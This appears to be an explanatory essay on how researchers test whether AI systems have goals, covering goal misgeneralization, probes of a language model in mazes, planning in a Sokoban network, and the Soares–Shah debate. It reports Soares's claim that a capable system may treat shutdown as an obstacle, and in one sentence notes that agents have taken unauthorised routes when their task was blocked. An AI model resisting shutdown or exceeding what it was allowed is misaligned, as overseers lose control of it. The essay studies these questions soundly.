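Running to the end of the level could serve either of two goals, reaching the wall or continuing right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by letting the character pass through the wall. The network went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet its estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. Someone inferring the network's goal from those estimates would have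 expected it to stop at the wall.

Going right is a goal in the minimal sense, because the network gets past many different obstacles to do it. Langosco and colleagues tested this kind of claim on a small grid, using Orseau, McGill and Legg's method for comparing goals with rules. After they moved the target, one policy still went reliably to the old location. Describing it as an agent took 14.1 nats, compared with 30 as a device, which favours the agent description by about 8 million to 1. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started somewhere else. Its probability of being an agent was only 7 per cent under the same method.

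The goal a network learned depended on how varied its training was. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made networks much more likely to go for it later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a network trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere. Moving the coin therefore reveals which goal a trained network has, but doing so during training also helps determine which goal it learns.

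Something that was useful in training can also become a goal in its own right. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, networks earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the networks still collected every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half the keys.

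### A language model in a maze

A user can give a language model a goal in one sentence, without training it on the task. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They placed the model on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with walls between the start and a target. Each turn, the model received a text map, reasoned about it, and chose to move up, down, left or right.

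A program that had only learned to go right would do badly on a mirrored grid. Arghal and colleagues mirrored and rotated the grids, and swapped the start with the target, but none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. Adding walls did make a significant difference. On open grids, every move was among the best available, but in mazes with no loops only two thirds were. The model might have been only weakly goal-directed, or it might just have been bad at solving mazes.

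In another test, a locked door blocked the way to the target, so the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the target in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key.

The 75 per cent figure covers only roughly two moves in every hundred, because about 97 per cent of the model's moves in these mazes were optimal. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring a player closer to any given square, so some wrong moves would go toward the key by chance. A third maze gives clearer evidence. It had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its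 training text that keys mean progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt did not always suppress this association.

They also used probes to examine the model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity, such as what is on a given square. Their best probe identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly before the model began reasoning. It nearly always detected the target, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the target, and it was poor at finding walls. Even on the largest grids, its best guess at the target's position was off by less than two steps on average.

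A blurred map could explain some of the model's mistakes, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on a map that misplaces the target. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves were among the best moves on the map decoded from the model. They conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these moves must have matched by chance, because two directions are often equally good. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better (87 per cent) than the decoded map (82.5 per cent), so the model must have been using information that the probe missed.

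Other probes, used to predict the model's route, got its next move right 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5 per cent before. Longer plans were easier to predict before the reasoning, when a probe got the first five moves exactly right in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would do so in 0.1 per cent of cases, but it is a weak baseline because routes often continue in one direction.

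A probe can find information that a network never uses. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the target or the player was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, so the evidence that the decoded map guides its moves is weak. GPT-OSS-20B's trouble with large mazes and its attraction to keys may not carry over to the much stronger language models that exist.

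### Ability and effort

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and his co-authors measured how fully eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic used their abilities. They ran the tests in spring 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all eight.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. A single measurement of an 8-centimetre block was typically off by 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 measurements was typically off by 0.2. The researchers first asked each model just to find the height of a block, which showed how accurately it could measure when it had nothing else to do. They then simulated the towers it would have built with that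 accuracy.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure more, and then built with the measurements it had. Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but its towers were still worse than they could have been.

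Two of the experiments tested persistence. In one, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still built about as well as their separate abilities predicted. In the other, a tower fell once it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that made fuller use of their abilities elsewhere generally rebuilt more, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern. Rebuilding shows that a model returns to its task after a setback, but not that it can find another method.

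Repetition can also be misleading. Some of the weaker models got stuck in a loop and kept issuing the same measurement command, so a large number of measurements could come from something like a habit. Conversely, a model that measures only once might be serving a different goal, such as keeping its answer short and finishing promptly. Developers often train models to do this, but the experiments scored only the goal in the prompt.

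### Plans inside a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives much stronger evidence that an internal plan controls what a network does. The network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or procedure for looking ahead.

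Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, often long before the network made the moves. The routes changed as the network computed. In one level, its first plan was to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and made the level impossible to finish. Within a few steps of internal computation, the network replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. Someone watching only the moves would have seen the longer route and no sign of the earlier plan.

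The researchers then changed the network's plans directly. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same place, where the network normally took the short one. They altered its activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never step on, and the first square of the long route as one it would. The network then took the long route and solved the level in 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of cases, depending on which of its three layers they altered. Random alterations of similar strength had this effect in only about 30 per cent of cases. Making the network push a box the long way round worked less often, in 56.2 to 80.6 per cent of cases, but much more often than random alterations did.

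This is close to a blocked-route test, with the block inside the network. The short route was still open on the board, but the network had stopped planning to use it and reached the same goal another way. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network planning around new walls that appear during a game and block the obvious route.

The Sokoban network is good evidence that goal-directed planning can be present before a route is blocked. An obstacle may change which plan the network ends up with, but the network already makes and rejects plans when the path is clear. It is debatable whether a frozen policy like this is an agent by itself under Kenton and colleagues' definition. The evidence also covers a narrow range of situations, mainly Sokoban levels. The probes found routes but no separate record of the goal.

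### What behaviour leaves open

Researchers often have only a system's behaviour as evidence. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that this evidence may not be enough to predict what an AI system will do in a new situation, even if the observer knows the system's goal and the system always chooses what it believes will work best.

In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It knows exactly how often each one works, and how recovery goes together with blood pressure. Doctors then start giving patients a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that only two in five of them had before. At least two models of how the body works fit everything the system has observed, but they favour different treatments for the new patients:

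| Patients | Model of the body | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug | First | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| Without the second drug | Second | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the second drug | First | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the second drug | Second | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

The models differ only in what they predict would happen to the other three in five patients if their blood pressure were different, which neither the system nor the observer has seen. The system will choose B for the new patients if it believes the first model, and A if it believes the second. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the system could, without inconsistency, believe B to be better by as much as 80 percentage points, or A to be better by as much as 40.

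The observer does even worse if the system has learned only that blood pressure will work differently in the new setting, not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the system's past behaviour then rules out no choice. They also consider a system whose real goal only overlaps with recovery. If a recovered patient satisfies that goal at least 90 per cent of the time, the system could believe A is better by as much as 64 points instead of 40. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals relate, any preference is possible.

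Watching the system in more settings narrows the range of goals and beliefs that could explain its behaviour. This fits the theorems on world models, in which an agent's decisions reveal its causal model only if the agent copes with a great many changes. A surprising choice at a new obstacle does not prove that the system has a hidden goal, since it may have the expected goal and an unexpected belief.

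### Soares on long tasks and wanting

Most of these experiments use tasks that take a few dozen steps. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks that longer tasks make goals hard to avoid. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he argues roughly as follows:

1. Long tasks in the real world, such as a large and novel engineering project, run into obstacles that nobody could have listed in advance.
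2. A system that wandered off toward something new at each obstacle would not finish.
3. A system that reliably finishes such tasks must therefore keep turning back toward the same target, whatever gets in its way.
4. To do that is to want the target "in the behaviorist sense".

Soares borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might begin to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares makes no claim about whether such a system has feelings or how it works inside.

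This is James's test applied to a long series of obstacles. The last step is nearly true by definition, as Soares admits, and anyone who thinks having a goal means being able to get round obstacles will accept it. The first three steps amount to a substantial claim about what long tasks require, and critics of the post doubt that it holds for all such tasks. For example, a novelist can foreshadow an ending by deciding on it first and then planting hints in the early chapters, which takes foresight but not much recovery from surprises.

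Some evidence links adaptability to success at complex work. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes short tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Agents' scores on one simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. We would expect such a correlation if Soares's argument is right. But stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the result doesn't show that programming depends on adaptability in particular.

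Soares adds two claims that matter more for safety. First, a system's target need not be the one its designers intended. Similarly, human desires for food, company and sex led our ancestors to have many descendants, but people with those desires also invented birth control. Second, a system that excels at removing obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

### Shah's tic-tac-toe players

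Rohin Shah, who now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, questioned predictions of this second kind five years before Soares's post. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), he compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One searches ahead for the best move, and the other looks up its moves in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program will still play perfectly, but the second will lose to almost anyone. Shah concludes that when we say a system has a goal, we mean to predict what it will do in new circumstances.

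On this view, a system's success in getting past one kind of obstacle is evidence of how it will handle similar obstacles, and weaker evidence of how it will handle different ones. A system that recovers well from software errors and missing files might or might not try to get round an off switch. That depends on how it learned to respond to instructions to stop, just as a CoinRun network's behaviour depends on where the coin was in training. AI agents have sometimes taken unauthorised routes when something blocked their task, but an agent may do this because it has a goal of its own, because it takes its instructions too literally, or because training rewarded similar shortcuts.

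Shah also suspects that people may credit a system with a goal because they don't understand it. Before Darwin, people explained the complexity of living things by a designer's intentions, and the theory of natural selection later let them make more detailed predictions. If "it is pursuing a goal" is only a first guess about a system that nobody understands, people should be much less sure of what that guess implies in extreme situations. Shah still agrees that if an advanced AI system has slightly wrong goals, the result could be disastrous.

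A reviewer of Soares's post accepted its main point, that being good at long tasks and being persistent are two descriptions of one fact, but gave three reasons the danger might not follow. A system could want to finish its task but want more strongly to act with integrity. Its designers could build its wants so that they don't carry over to situations such as a chance to seize control. Or people could decide not to build systems that do long tasks unsupervised. The first two possibilities accept that the system has goals, and depend on which other goals it has and in which situations each one applies. Researchers could partly test this by varying the obstacles.

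### The goal in the prompt

Another reply to Soares is that a language model agent's goal comes from its prompt, not from the model. Suppose a simple program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step toward some result, lists everything that has gone wrong so far, and carries out each answer. The program and the model together keep finding new routes to the result, so they want it in Soares's sense. But the model has only answered a series of prompts, and it would supply steps toward the opposite result just as readily if prompted to.

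Soares's defenders answer that this still counts as wanting. A system whose wants are visible and easy to change would be much safer than one with hidden wants, but his argument is about whether capable systems have wants at all. Similarly, a thermostat's set point comes from whoever turned the dial, but the thermostat still keeps the room at that temperature. So the disagreement is partly about where to draw the boundary of the system.

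Some agents store their goals in a place we can identify. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents that combine a language model with text files of memories, plans and aims. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's description included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into its plans. Its goal was a sentence in a file, which an experimenter could find and rewrite. This stored goal is close to the inner state that Okasha looked for in embryos.

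However, some of the behaviour comes from the model rather than the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B's prompt gave it no reason to collect a useless key, and a model that measures blocks carelessly may be following a preference for brevity that it learned in training. A model that does whatever its prompt asks could also have the goal of following instructions. A reader commenting on Shah's post similarly asks why doing what another agent likes should not count as a goal.

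An experimenter could separate the influence of the prompt from that of training by changing the instruction halfway through a task. If the goal comes entirely from the prompt, the agent should switch to the new target at once, work around obstacles to reach it, and ignore the old one even when it is easy to reach. If the agent keeps drifting toward something neither instruction mentioned, that tendency must come from somewhere else, most likely training. If it tries to restore the old instruction, it has a goal that the new prompt did not replace.

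### A useful fiction or evidence of real goals

Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how seriously to take talk of goals. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treat Dennett's intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what a system is like. In their view, a chess program doesn't necessarily want to protect its queen just because it is convenient to say so. They find no strong evidence that language models have the intentions and forms of agency that people attribute to them.

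The main argument for caution in attributing goals to artificial agents is that people see intentions very easily. Adults who watch simple shapes moving on a screen describe chases and fights, and users credited ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, with understanding and empathy. Language makes the effect stronger, because until recently only people could keep up a varied conversation. Freire and colleagues call the result "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. This is a good reason to distrust what a language model writes about its own wishes, since its training text is full of people describing theirs. It is a weaker objection to experiments in which researchers block a system's route or alter its plan, because those results don't depend on how human the system seems.

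Dennett himself was less cautious, and would not have called the goals of a reliably predictable system a fiction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote him on this and reach a similar conclusion about agents like those in Smallville. One popular theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent planning the party meets that condition, and it would be hard to explain what all its conversations had in common without referring to the party.

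On another theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, so language agents have no desires if they have no conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this theory is probably wrong, because someone could act from duty without any pleasure. Even if it is right, it concerns conscious desire and not goals in the minimal sense.

The philosopher Christian List takes the realist position between these two in *Can AI systems have free will*. He compares a successful explanation in terms of goals to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. By his test, an inner state controls an action if the system would not have acted that way without the state, and would still have done so with the state in similar circumstances.

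The Sokoban network's plans do well on this test, because altering them changed the player's route in most of the levels. The map that Arghal and colleagues decoded does much less well, because changing the model's activity in one layer had no effect. Freire and colleagues make the same distinction when they warn that information researchers can decode from a system may not affect what the system does. Sceptics and realists would accept the same kind of evidence on this point.

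The Smallville party could be used to test whether an agent really has a goal. An experimenter could delete the sentence about the party and see whether the agent stops inviting people. In another run, the experimenter could keep the sentence but close the venue, and see whether the agent looks for a new one. If the agent did both, and did the same with other aims and obstacles, it would be hard to call the goal a fiction, even though a programmer could remove it by editing one line of text.
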